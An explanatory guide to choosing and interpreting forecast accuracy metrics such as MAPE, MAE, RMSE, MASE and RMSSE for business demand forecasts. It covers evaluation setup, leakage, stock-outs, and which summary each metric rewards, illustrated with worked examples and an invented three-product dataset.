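# Choosing and interpreting forecast accuracy metrics for business forecasts

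## What to settle before computing any metric

Forecast accuracy metrics summarize how far a set of forecasts were from the actual outcomes. Businesses apply them to forecasts of demand, sales, revenue and staffing, mostly to choose between forecasting methods and to check whether a current method still works. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average miss as a percentage of the actual value. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is a typical miss in the units of the data, with extra weight on large misses. For forecasts given as ranges, interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the range.

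Every accuracy metric compares forecasts with matching outcomes. If an analyst pairs them carelessly, a poor method can score well on any metric.

### The parts of a forecast

In *A simple example*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, a planner has 50 weeks of demand history for one product and wants forecasts for weeks 51 to 60. The forecast origin is the moment when the planner makes the forecast, here the end of week 50, and the forecast can use only information available by then. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks, so it is one week for week 51 and three weeks for week 53.

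The planner uses exponential smoothing, which averages past demand and weights recent weeks more heavily. This gives 2,752 units for week 51. A single number like this is called a point forecast. Demand in the example has no trend or seasonal pattern, so the point forecast for every later week is also 2,752, and only the uncertainty around it grows.

A prediction interval expresses that uncertainty as a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. The 80% interval for week 51 runs from 2,154 to 3,350 units. Its ends are quantiles, the values below which a stated share of outcomes should fall. Demand should fall below 2,154 about one time in ten and below 3,350 about nine times in ten.

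The goods are perishable and arrive two weeks after the planner orders them, and the planner orders every week, so today's order has to meet demand in week 53. Ordering 2,752 units would leave roughly a 50% chance of running short. A planner who wants an 85% chance of meeting all demand needs the 85% quantile for week 53, which is about 3,260 units. That figure depends on the standard deviation of the errors three weeks ahead, which is 489 units in the example. Using the one-week-ahead standard deviation of 467 units instead would make the order about two dozen units too small. The difference is small because demand in the example is fairly stable, and it would be larger for a product whose sales level shifts more.

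The order of 3,260 is a decision based on a forecast, and analysts should keep the two separate when they score accuracy. *Choice under uncertainty*, from the same textbook, describes a firm that expects to sell 100,000 units, gives its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and orders 120,000 from its manufacturer in case demand runs high. All three numbers can be sensible, but only the first is a forecast. Analysts who score the target against sales will find a steady upward bias that isn't in the forecast. Companies do confuse forecasts with targets. Paul Goodwin, who researches judgment in forecasting, writes in the practitioner journal Foresight (2025) that political interference remains widespread and often yields forecasts of what the organisation wants to happen. He adds that firms rarely assess uncertainty formally, so most still use only point forecasts.

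### Error, bias and accuracy

The error is the forecast minus the actual. A forecast of 10 against an actual of 8 has an error of +2, so positive errors are over-forecasts and negative errors are under-forecasts. Many people subtract the forecast from the actual instead, especially in statistics and machine learning. *Error measures*, the textbook's chapter on metrics, notes that the book switches convention in its treatment of exponential smoothing. Readers need to know which convention a report uses, because an average error of −40 units means the business has been ordering too little under the first and too much under the second.

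The mean error is the average of the errors with their signs kept. It measures bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs before averaging, so it measures how large the misses are. Errors of +2 and −2 give a mean error of zero and an MAE of 2.

A forecast can be unbiased and still inaccurate. *Error measures* shows this with ten months of demand that alternates between 10 and 12 units. A flat forecast of 11 is alternately one unit too high and one unit too low, so its mean error is 0 and its MAE is 1. A second forecast alternates between 9.5 and 11.5, always half a unit below actual demand. It is biased, with a mean error of −0.5, but its MAE is only 0.5.

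The better forecast depends on how it will be used. The flat forecast may work well for a business that can carry stock from one month to the next, because its misses cancel out, but a business that has to staff each month separately gains more from a forecast that follows the swings. Adding half a unit every month would remove the second forecast's bias and make it exact, though real biases are seldom so regular.

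The mean error of a real forecast is almost never exactly zero, so forecasters need a way to tell bias from chance. One common check is the tracking signal, the running sum of the errors divided by the MAE. As a rule of thumb, a signal that stays outside the range from −4 to +4 is evidence of bias. In the example, the flat forecast's signal stays between 0 and 1. The other forecast's signal passes −4 in the fifth month and reaches −10 by the tenth, so the check flags the forecast with the smaller errors as biased.

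### Setting up the scoring

Forecasts should be scored on data that wasn't used to build them. In the stock example, the software chose how heavily to weight recent weeks after processing all 50 of them, so its fitted value for week 2 uses information that nobody had in week 1. *Forecasting competitions*, another chapter of the textbook, shows how misleading such fitted values can be. It fits four curves to 12 months of a hard-to-forecast series: a flat line, a sloping line, a parabola and a cubic. Each more flexible curve matches those 12 months more closely but forecasts the next six months less accurately, the cubic disastrously so, because the flexible curves fitted noise.

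The usual remedy is to withhold the most recent data, say the third of three years, from whoever builds the forecast. An analyst who checks a method against the withheld year, adjusts it and checks again has begun fitting the method to that year too. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, requires an untouched period whenever the results on the last one have led to a redesign.

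Holding data back once, with a single origin, gives only one forecast per horizon for each product, which is little evidence for judging a model. An outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more appropriate one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). A single test period may also fall in an unusual season, such as the Christmas rush (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*).

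Repeating the exercise from several origins reduces the risk. With 24 months of data, an analyst can forecast months 19 to 21 from the end of month 18, then months 20 to 22 from the end of month 19, and so on until the data run out. This gives 12 scored forecasts from four origins, compared with three from one origin. The analyst has to record how far ahead each forecast was made, because forecasting June with data through May is a different test from forecasting it with data through April. The forecasts also overlap, so 12 of them provide less evidence than 12 independent trials, which matters when testing whether the difference between two methods is real.

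Accuracy should be measured at the horizon at which the business decides. The stock planner commits three weeks ahead, so one-week-ahead accuracy would make the forecast behind the order look better than it is. Averaging over all horizons hides the problem, since a method that does well one step ahead can do badly far out, where trend and season matter more than last week's movements. The stated horizon can also be wrong. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model whose inputs include totals for the whole day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who start at nine in the morning are in effect using a same-day forecast. Kazemzadeh and Naderi guard against a similar mistake in 30-day forecasts. If the test feeds each day's actual sales back into the model, it measures a series of updated forecasts instead of the one the planner would have had on day one.

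Even a correctly measured error needs to be compared with the error of a benchmark forecast. The simplest benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. For a product with a strong season, the value from the same point in the previous season is a better benchmark. These benchmarks can be hard to beat. When a series moves up and down purely at random from its last value, the naive forecast is the best possible one, and any method that beats it in a test has been lucky. *Know your time series* cites an estimate that the available methods do not improve on simple ones in almost half of series. In the 2024 VN1 competition, more than 250 individuals or teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 item-location combinations, with one blind submission each in the final phase. Surprisingly few beat the naive forecast, according to Foresight.

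The benchmark and the method must be tested on the same origins, horizons and information. A chart is a poor substitute for this comparison. When the origin moves forward one period at a time, the naive forecast is the line of actuals shifted one step to the right, and most people will take that for an excellent fit.

### Keeping the future out

The last requirement is to score the forecast as originally issued. Planners often adjust a model's output by hand, and if the adjusted figure overwrites the original, nobody can later tell whether the model or the adjustment caused the error. The data behind the forecast need the same care because companies keep revising their records. Kazemzadeh and Naderi would store two dates for each record, when the event happened and when the forecasting system could have known about it. If a company posts a corrected invoice in May for a March sale, a forecast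 issued in April could not have used the correction.

Leakage occurs when a forecast uses information from after the forecast origin. For example, if a retailer tests an ice cream forecast using the actual weather, the method will look more accurate than it will be in live use, when only a weather forecast is available. Promotions can cause the same problem, because the final promotion calendar may differ from the plan that existed at the origin.

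Data preparation can also cause leakage that is easy to miss. Smoothing or rescaling a whole series before holding part of it back lets the held-back values influence the earlier ones. When one model is trained on many series, leakage can occur between products. If the training history of one series includes the COVID-19 shock and the test period of another begins before it, the model has been trained on information that would not have been available when the forecast was made.

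Kazemzadeh and Naderi found faults in their own tests of prototypes, which used invented data for 30 combinations of product and region. One input, a rolling summary of recent sales, included sales from the day the model was meant to predict. Some tests also fitted the model to the full series before scoring it. The later tests had an average percentage error of about 10%, which would look respectable, but Kazemzadeh and Naderi decline to treat it as evidence of accuracy.

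### When sales are not demand

Most companies record what they sold, which can be less than what customers wanted. If customers ask for 100 units and the shelf holds 60, the company records 60. Statisticians call such data censored. A forecast of 100, which matched demand, then gets an error of +40, and a forecast of 60 gets an error of zero. *Know your time series* warns that if the shelf is empty for the whole held-back period, any forecast near zero will look very good. A company that picks its method on such a test will order less, run out more often and record even lower sales, which it will then use in the next test.

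The distortion affects the forecast as well as the score, because the method is fitted to the same capped history. *Predicting Demand from Sales Data in the Presence of Stockouts*, a mathematical analysis, finds that the resulting bias depends on how often stock runs out, how variable demand is relative to its average, and how strongly demand in one period is related to demand in the next. When a product is out of stock, some customers buy a substitute, so the substitute's sales overstate its demand.

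Forecasting software can adjust sales upward for stock-outs if the company has recorded them, but the adjusted figure is an estimate. Kazemzadeh and Naderi prefer to label the affected days and leave the recorded sales unchanged. They treat zeros the same way, because a day with no sales, a closed shop and a broken data feed can all appear as 0. An analyst evaluating forecasts should at least identify the stock-out periods and report the scores with and without them.

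### Three products

The small invented dataset below has none of these faults. Two models made one-week-ahead point forecasts for three products over four weeks, without access to the outcomes, and no product ran out of stock. Product A sells in large volumes, product B sells in moderate volumes, and product C is a critical spare part that customers rarely need.

| Product | Series | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
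|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Actual | 1000 | 1100 | 900 | 1000 |
| A | Model 1 | 1050 | 1050 | 1000 | 950 |
| A | Model 2 | 1020 | 1080 | 950 | 980 |
| B | Actual | 100 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| B | Models 1 and 2 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| C | Actual | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| C | Model 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On product A, Model 1 forecasts 12.5 units a week too high on average and Model 2 forecasts 7.5 too high. On product B, both models make the same forecasts, which are wrong every week but have a mean error of zero. On product C, Model 1 has a mean error of zero, while Model 2 forecasts 2 units a week too low on average, which equals the average demand. Four weeks is far too few to judge which model is better, and a missing spare part may cost much more than a surplus one.

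## Deciding which number the forecast should state: mean, median or another summary

A point forecast reduces a range of possible outcomes to one number, and there are several reasonable ways to choose it. Suppose a product sells 10 units in four weeks out of five and 110 units in the fifth, when a large customer orders. Its mean weekly demand is 30 and its median, the value with half of the outcomes on either side, is 10. Forecasting 30 every week gives the right total for the year but is wrong every week, while forecasting 10 is exactly right in most weeks but misses two thirds of the year's volume.

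The best point forecast depends on the error measure, even when the forecaster knows the distribution of demand exactly. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) generates data from a known log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. The best forecast is about 4.5 under squared error, about 2.5 under absolute error and about 1 under absolute percentage error.

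The three numbers differ because the distribution is lopsided. The mean and median are equal when outcomes spread evenly around their center, and they are usually close for a steady, high-volume product. The gap tends to widen as products sell more slowly or more erratically, because demand can't fall below zero but can occasionally be very large.

### The best forecast under each metric

For squared error, the proof starts by splitting each error into two parts, the distance from the forecast to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome. Squaring the sum of these parts gives a cross term, which averages to zero because deviations from a mean always cancel out. That leaves:

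average squared error = variance of the outcomes + (forecast − mean)²

The average squared error equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between the forecast and the mean. The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the average is smallest when the forecast equals the mean. RMSE is the square root of this average, so the same forecast minimizes it.

Raising a forecast by one unit increases the absolute error by one unit for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by one unit for every outcome above it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error while more than half of the probability lies above it, so the expected error is lowest at the median.

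Absolute percentage error follows the same logic, except that an error of one unit counts for more when the actual is small. It is 50% of an actual of 2 but only 1% of an actual of 100. Each outcome's weight is therefore its probability divided by its value, and raising the forecast lowers the expected error only while the outcomes above it carry more than half of the total weight. The best forecast is the median of the distribution formed by rescaling these weights to sum to 1. This distribution gives small outcomes more weight than the original does, so its median can't be higher than the original median.

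Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proves a general version of this result. If a metric multiplies an error by a weight that depends only on the actual value, the best forecast is the same summary (mean, median or other) as without the weight, but computed from the reweighted distribution. For squared percentage error, for example, the best forecast is the mean of the reweighted distribution.

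Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, illustrate the effect by treating rolls of a fair six-sided die as demand. If the forecast is always the average roll, 3.5, a roll of 1 gives an absolute percentage error of 250%, a roll of 2 gives 75%, and the remaining rolls give between 12.5% and 42%. The average over the six faces is 71%. The table shows the same calculation for other forecasts, along with the two other metrics.

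| Constant forecast | Mean squared error | MAE | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.17 | 2.50 | 59% |
| 2 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 52% |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 61% |
| 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.50 | 71% |
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 81% |

For a roll of a fair die, expected squared error is lowest at the mean, 3.5. MAE is lowest anywhere from 3 to 4, because half of the faces lie on each side. MAPE is lowest at 2, which is the median when each face is weighted by 1 divided by its value. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which sum to 2.45. Face 1 has a weight of 1.0, less than half of the total, while faces 1 and 2 together have 1.5, more than half. Even a forecast of 1, the lowest possible roll, has a lower MAPE than the unbiased forecast of 3.5.

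### Why MAPE selects low forecasts

Sales forecasts are never negative, so the percentage error of an under-forecast can't exceed 100%, but the error of an over-forecast has no upper limit. Suppose demand will be either 50 or 100. Forecasting 100 when demand is 50 gives an error of 100%, while forecasting 50 when demand is 100 gives an error of 50%, although both miss by 50 units. If the outcomes are equally likely, the low forecast has an expected MAPE of 25% and the high one 50%. The low forecast remains the best choice under MAPE until the probability of the higher demand exceeds two-thirds.

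This matters most when a company compares methods, because choosing by MAPE systematically favors those whose predictions are too low. Tofallis (2015) points this out in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*. He adds that practitioners generally don't know this, although surveys show that MAPE is the most widely used accuracy measure in business.

The choice of summary also matters when a company rewards people for accuracy. *Error measures* describes how a statistically savvy forecaster might be tempted to cut every number from the software by, say, 10%. This improves the score but makes the forecast worse. According to *Tumbling dice* (2011), a post on the software vendor SAS's blog, the likely result is chronic stock shortages and poor customer service.

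Gneiting's simulation shows an extreme case of this effect. He generated 100,000 days of a highly volatile asset value, which averages 1 over the long run, and scored three forecasters. The statistician knows how the data arise and forecasts the true mean for each day, the optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and a MAPE about one eighteenth as large.

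The statistician's mistake was to give one number for every metric. A fourth forecaster had the same knowledge but fitted his forecast to each metric. He matched her on squared error and had the lowest absolute error, 0.86. His best forecast under MAPE was barely above zero, which gives a MAPE of 100%. The asset value sometimes comes so close to zero that any sizable forecast produces enormous percentage errors. Few business series are that extreme, but the simulation still shows that a good MAPE does not prove skill.

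Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual favors high forecasts rather than low ones, because larger outcomes get more weight. For the die, the best forecast becomes 5. In Gneiting's simulation, the optimist beat both the statistician and the pessimist on this metric.

### The log of forecast over actual

Tofallis proposes scoring the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual. A forecast of twice the actual scores +0.69 and a forecast of half the actual scores −0.69, so the two errors count equally once squared. MAPE counts them as 100% and 50%. For small errors, the log ratio is close to the percentage error, so a log ratio of 0.05 means the forecast was about 5% too high.

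Tofallis tested the measure in simulations where errors grow in proportion to the size of the variable, as they often do in sales data. It was far better than MAPE at picking the right model. He also proved that a regression that minimizes the squared log ratios predicts the geometric mean, which for n values is the nth root of their product.

The geometric mean is below the ordinary mean whenever outcomes vary. For the die it is 2.99, which is below the mean of 3.5 but much closer to it than MAPE's 2. The log ratio removes the bias for someone who thinks in ratios and reduces it for someone who needs the average number of units. Averaging the absolute log ratios instead of the squared ones targets the ordinary median.

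On product A in the three-product dataset, the square root of the average squared log ratio is 0.068 for Model 1 and 0.032 for Model 2, or typical misses of about 7% and 3%. On product B, where the models agree, it is 0.161. The measure can't score product C because one actual and all of Model 2's forecasts are zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Forecasts that have to add up

*Forecasting hierarchies* notes that many companies forecast a total by summing their product forecasts, often without thinking of it as a method. The sum is a sound forecast of the total only if the product forecasts are means. The mean of a total always equals the sum of the means, however the products are related, but this doesn't generally hold for medians or for the reweighted medians that minimize MAPE.

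Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, calculates the best forecasts for two products. Demand for each follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, a right-skewed distribution of positive values. The best forecast for each product is the mean, 2, under squared error and the median, 1.678, under MAE. Under MAPE, it is the median of the distribution obtained by multiplying the demand density, y·e^(−y), by 1/y. This gives e^(−y), an exponential distribution with a median of 0.693.

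If demand for the two products is independent, their total demand follows a gamma distribution with shape 4, and the same steps give its best forecasts. Kolassa also simulated pairs of products whose demand tends to rise and fall together (correlation 0.78) and pairs whose demand tends to move in opposite directions (correlation −0.66).

| Metric | Best forecast per product | Sum of the two | Best total, independent | Best total, moving together | Best total, moving oppositely |
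|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

For independent products, the MAPE-optimal forecast of the total is 2.674, almost twice the 1.386 that comes from adding the product forecasts. The gap is smaller when demand for the products rises and falls together, because the total then behaves much like one product on a larger scale. When demand moves in opposite directions, highs in one product offset lows in the other, so the total varies less. Its best forecasts under MAE and MAPE then rise toward the mean of 4, while the sums of the product forecasts do not change.

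The problem gets worse as the number of products grows. With 100 independent products of this kind, average total demand is 200 and the MAPE-optimal forecast of the total is about 199, but the MAPE-optimal product forecasts add up to only 69. A company that used that sum would plan for about a third of its average demand. The medians add up to 168, which is 16% below average demand. Geometric means don't add up either, since the geometric mean is 1.53 for each of the original two products and 3.51 for their total.

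Few people expect other quantiles to add up. The 95% quantile of total demand at several sites, the level demand will stay below 95% of the time, is almost always lower than the sum of the sites' own 95% quantiles, because the sites rarely all have a busy week at once. Kolassa argues that a MAPE-optimal forecast is no more suitable for adding than a 95% quantile.

### Slow sellers and the zero forecast

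For products that rarely sell, even MAE can lead to a useless forecast. Poisson demand, the standard model for independent purchases that arrive at a steady average rate, has a median of zero when the average is at most about 0.69 units per period. The forecast that minimizes MAE is then zero in every period. *Error measures* gives examples with averages of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.6, about 55% of periods have no sales, so the median is zero.

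When demand averages 0.6 units, always forecasting zero has an expected MAE of 0.60, because its error equals demand in every period. The unbiased forecast of 0.6 has an expected MAE of 0.66. An analyst choosing by MAE would pick the zero forecast, which implies holding no stock. Expected squared error favors the unbiased forecast, at 0.60 versus 0.96 for zero.

Scaling MAE doesn't help, because MASE and WAPE rank forecasts the same way MAE does. MASE divides MAE by the historical error of a naive forecast, and WAPE divides total absolute error by total actual volume. Neither divisor depends on the forecast being tested. The problem is easy to spot with WAPE because a forecast of zero in every period always scores exactly 100%. In the example, the unbiased forecast scores about 110%, so it looks worse than always forecasting zero.

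*Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that spare parts, whose demand is typically intermittent, make up over half of inventory. The study scores point forecasts with a scaled squared error, as did the M5 competition, a large forecasting contest on retail sales with many intermittent series.

The mean error remains a valid check on bias for such products, but it needs a lot of data because a long run of zeros can occur by chance, and any forecast above zero looks biased during that run. Product C in the three-product dataset sells often enough that its median over the four weeks is 2, so Model 2's zero forecasts gain no advantage on absolute error.

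### The dispute over naming the target first

Gneiting argues that it is not meaningful to ask for a forecast without saying what it should summarize and then score it with whatever metric is at hand. He says the company can instead tell forecasters the metric in advance, so that they can fit their forecasts to it, or name the summary it wants and score forecasts with a metric that this summary minimizes. He calls such a metric consistent for the summary.

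Gneiting accepts the common advice to report several metrics, as long as all of them are consistent for the same summary. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census on five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. Gneiting calls it an impossible task to minimize both, because they have different best answers. In a forecasting competition with metrics that conflict like this, he would let entrants submit a different forecast for each.

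Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes (2023) wrote *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* for analysts who forecast at several levels, such as product, region and company, and who need the forecasts at each level to add up to the level above. They discuss series with different scales and units, intermittent demand, forecast horizons and decisions with several objectives. They don't recommend MAPE, but according to Kolassa, one of their recommendations allows scaled absolute errors such as MASE and WAPE.

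Kolassa finds most of their arguments convincing but objects to this one. He argues that if forecasts have to add up, only squared error or a metric built from weighted squared errors makes sense, because the mean is the only one of these summaries that adds up. He makes an exception for MAE and MASE when the forecast distributions are symmetric, a condition that daily sales of single items in single shops don't meet.

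How much the disagreement matters depends on the data. For high-volume products with roughly symmetric errors, the median and the mean nearly coincide, and MASE will seldom mislead. For slow sellers, Kolassa's objection is decisive, because a metric that scores zero as the best forecast for every product can't be right when total sales are clearly above zero. It is reasonable to want scores that are comparable across levels, but a scaled squared error, like the one used in the M5 competition, also provides them and is still minimized by forecasting the mean. It is, however, more sensitive to a few large misses.

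Gneiting and Kolassa would both prefer that forecasters issue the whole distribution of outcomes, so that a company could take whichever summary it needs. Until forecasters do, a company that insists on forecasts that add up and also have the lowest MAPE could look for the best compromise. Kolassa sees that as a sign that the company is deeply confused about what it wants.

### Choosing the summary from the decision

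Rostami-Tabar recommends that a company first decide what the forecast is for, then work out which summary that use requires, choose a metric consistent with that summary, and only then start modeling.

Any forecast that someone will add up or multiply by a price should be a mean and should be evaluated with squared error. This applies to budgets, revenue plans, annual volumes and regional totals built from product forecasts. It also applies to most forecasts that pass through several departments, because the forecaster can rarely rule out that someone will sum them.

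The median suits a narrower set of uses, where each period stands alone and a unit too many costs as much as a unit too few. A manager who staffs each day separately, and pays as much for an idle hour as for an hour of overtime, should plan for the median day and judge the forecast by MAE. If the two costs differ, as they usually do for stock, the right number is a different quantile, determined by those costs. Few if any business decisions call for the MAPE-optimal number, because the cost of a surplus unit would have to be inversely proportional to how much customers bought.

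The way models are fitted and compared should match the chosen summary. Fitting by least squares estimates the mean, but an analyst who then ranks the models by MAPE will tend to favor those that forecast too low. To find out which summary an existing system produces, an analyst can compare total forecasts with total actuals over a long period. If the system forecasts means, the two totals should be close. Forecast totals well below actuals, especially for products with slow, erratic sales, suggest that the system forecasts medians or has been tuned to a percentage error.

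One product may need more than one forecast number. A company can use the mean for its budget and a high quantile of the same distribution for stock orders, as long as it labels each number and scores it with a metric that suits it.

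## Using RMSE and MAE, and comparing series of different size

The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) both summarize a set of errors in the units of the data. For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ, each a forecast minus its actual, the formulas are:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

The average under the square root is the mean squared error (MSE). It is in squared units, such as squared dollars, and taking the square root converts it back to the original units. In the three-product dataset, Model 1's errors on product A were +50, −50, +100 and −50 units. Its MAE is 250 / 4 = 62.5. The squared errors add up to 17,500, so the MSE is 4,375 and the RMSE is 66.1.

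Forecasting the median minimizes expected MAE, while forecasting the mean minimizes expected RMSE. Means add up across series and medians generally don't, which is a reason to prefer RMSE when forecasts need to be summed. RMSE also gives more weight to large errors.

### Bias and variance inside the squared error

MSE splits exactly into two parts:

MSE = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

The algebra is the same as in the proof that the mean minimizes squared error. The variance here is the average squared deviation of the errors from their own mean.

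For product C, Model 1 forecasts 2 units every week and Model 2 forecasts 0. Because both forecasts are constant, their errors have the same variance, 2.5. Model 1 has no bias, so its MSE is also 2.5. Model 2 is 2 units too low on average, which adds 2² = 4 and gives an MSE of 6.5. Adding 2 units to each of Model 2's forecasts would remove this difference. On product A, Model 1's mean error of 12.5 accounts for only 156 of its MSE of 4,375, so correcting the bias would barely reduce it. Reducing the rest would require a better model or better information.

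For an unbiased forecast, the RMSE is the standard deviation of the errors. Stock planners need that figure, measured at the horizon they order for, to set safety stock.

### The ratio of RMSE to MAE

RMSE is never below MAE, because MSE − MAE² is the variance of the absolute errors, which can't be negative. The two metrics are equal only when all the errors have the same absolute size. RMSE is largest relative to MAE when the forecast is exact in every period but one. It is then √n times MAE, or about 3.16 times with ten forecasts.

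For normally distributed errors with no bias, RMSE is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times MAE. A much higher ratio usually means that there are a few large misses among many small ones, and the analyst should find out when the large ones happened.

A high ratio of RMSE to MAE is normal for slow sellers. Always forecasting zero for Poisson demand that averages 0.6 units gives an expected MAE of 0.60 and an RMSE of 0.98, a ratio of 1.63, without any unusual event. A large, steady bias pulls the ratio toward 1 because every miss is about the same size. The analyst should also compute the ratio separately for each product. Pooling all of Model 1's errors gives a ratio of 1.49, but only because product A's errors are so much larger than product C's.

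### How one large miss changes the scores

*Error measures* takes its earlier example, ten months of demand alternating between 10 and 12 units, and changes one month's actual from 10 to 20 while keeping the forecasts the same. The flat forecast of 11 now misses that month by 9 units instead of 1, which raises its MAE from 1 to 1.8 and its RMSE from 1 to 3.

| | Flat forecast: MAE | Flat forecast: RMSE | Zigzag forecast: MAE | Zigzag forecast: RMSE |
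|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One actual changed to 20 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.35 |

The zigzag forecast, which is always half a unit below the original demand, had the lower RMSE and MAE before the change. Afterwards it still has the lower MAE, but the flat forecast has the lower RMSE. Neither forecast predicted the jump. The flat forecast happened to be 1.5 units higher that month, and squaring the errors makes this outweigh nine months in which the zigzag forecast was closer.

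This sensitivity is useful when a miss twice as large does more than twice the damage. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, mention droughts, power shortages and the cash flow of a financially weak company. The same can be true of staffing, where overtime may cover a shortfall of ten hours but a shortfall of a hundred can close a site.

RMSE's sensitivity to large errors is a nuisance when the error comes from a typing mistake or a one-off event that no method could have forecast. *Error measures* recommends checking every large error and, if it doesn't matter to the business, leaving it out or switching to an absolute measure. The rule for exclusions should be set before anyone sees the scores, because an analyst who has seen them can easily drop the periods where a favored method did badly. Outliers affect MAE too. It rose by 80%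 in the example, and Davydenko and Fildes (2016) note in *Forecast Error Measures* that absolute errors tend to have a long right tail, which makes their average unstable.

### Why pooled errors hide small products

An MAE of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. Neither MAE nor RMSE adjusts for sales volume, so when an analyst pools the errors of several products, the largest product dominates the result.

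| Product | MAE, Model 1 | MAE, Model 2 | RMSE, Model 1 | RMSE, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5 | 27.5 | 66.1 | 30.4 |
| B | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| All 12 forecasts pooled | 26.3 | 14.8 | 39.3 | 19.8 |

Model 2's pooled RMSE is about half of Model 1's, although Model 2 never forecasts any sales of the critical spare part. Product A accounts for 94.5% of Model 1's squared error and product C for only 0.05%. If Model 1 had forecast 10 spare parts every week, five times average demand, its pooled RMSE would have risen only from 39.3 to 39.5. Product A dominates pooled MAE less, but it still accounts for 79% of Model 1's absolute error, compared with 2% for product C.

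The result also depends on the units. If the company counted product A in cases of 100, Model 1's pooled RMSE would be 9.18 and Model 2's would be 9.25, so Model 1 would rank first even though neither the forecasts nor the business had changed.

Pooling raw errors is reasonable when the products share a unit and an error of one unit costs about the same for each. Otherwise the analyst has to put the errors on a common scale first, or weight them by value.

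### Armstrong and Collopy's test of RMSE

Armstrong and Collopy studied how much the choice of error measure affects comparisons between forecasting methods. They used forecasts of 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, a 1982 contest on 1,001 series. They divided each set into five groups of about 20 series, then used each of six error measures to rank 11 forecasting methods (13 for the quarterly data) within each group. A reliable measure should rank the methods similarly in every group, so they compared the groups' rankings using rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

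Three of the six measures compare each forecast with the naive forecast for the same period. The relative absolute error is the forecast's absolute error divided by the naive forecast's. If the actual is 115, a forecast of 120 and a naive forecast of 105 give a relative absolute error of 5/10 = 0.5. GMRAE is the geometric mean of these ratios across series, MdRAE is their median, and Percent Better is the share of forecasts that are more accurate than the naive one.

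| Measure | Average rank correlation between groups | Series needed for the same statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 19 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 18 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 55 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 |

The last column applies to annual forecasts one year ahead. For quarterly forecasts eight quarters ahead, the RMSE rankings had an average correlation of −0.13, so a method's rank in one group was no use for predicting its rank in another. Armstrong and Collopy also cite a reanalysis of the full M-competition, in which five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings.

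They conclude that researchers shouldn't use RMSE to generalize about accuracy across series. Their evidence supports this well for the version they tested, which pools raw errors from series in different units, with one forecast origin per series. They didn't test a scaled RMSE, and they say their conclusions don't necessarily apply to a single series. They also rate RMSE as good, and the relative measures as poor, for their relationship to decisions.

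Percent Better was the most reliable measure, but reliability alone isn't enough. This measure ignores the size of the errors, so a method that narrowly beats the naive forecast on nine products and fails disastrously on the tenth would score 90%.

### MASE and RMSSE step by step

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard measure for comparing forecast accuracy across series. MASE divides a method's errors by the typical error of the naive forecast over the history of the same series.

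For product C, suppose that sales in the five weeks before the forecast origin were 1, 3, 1, 4 and 3.

1. The naive forecast repeats the previous week's value, so its historical errors are 2, 2, 3 and 1 units in absolute terms. Their average, 2, is the scale.
2. On the four test weeks, the MAE is 1.5 for Model 1 and 2 for Model 2.
3. Dividing by the scale gives a MASE of 0.75 for Model 1 and 1.00 for Model 2.
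4. Repeating this for every product and averaging gives one number per model.

For strongly seasonal products, the usual scale is the error of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season.

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors. It divides the MSE on the test weeks by the average squared historical error of the naive forecast, then takes the square root. For product C, the squared historical errors are 4, 4, 9 and 1. Their average is 4.5, and the square root of that is 2.12. The table assumes that the naive forecast had a historical MAE of 100 units and RMSE of 120 units for product A, and an MAE of 25 and RMSE of 30 for product B.

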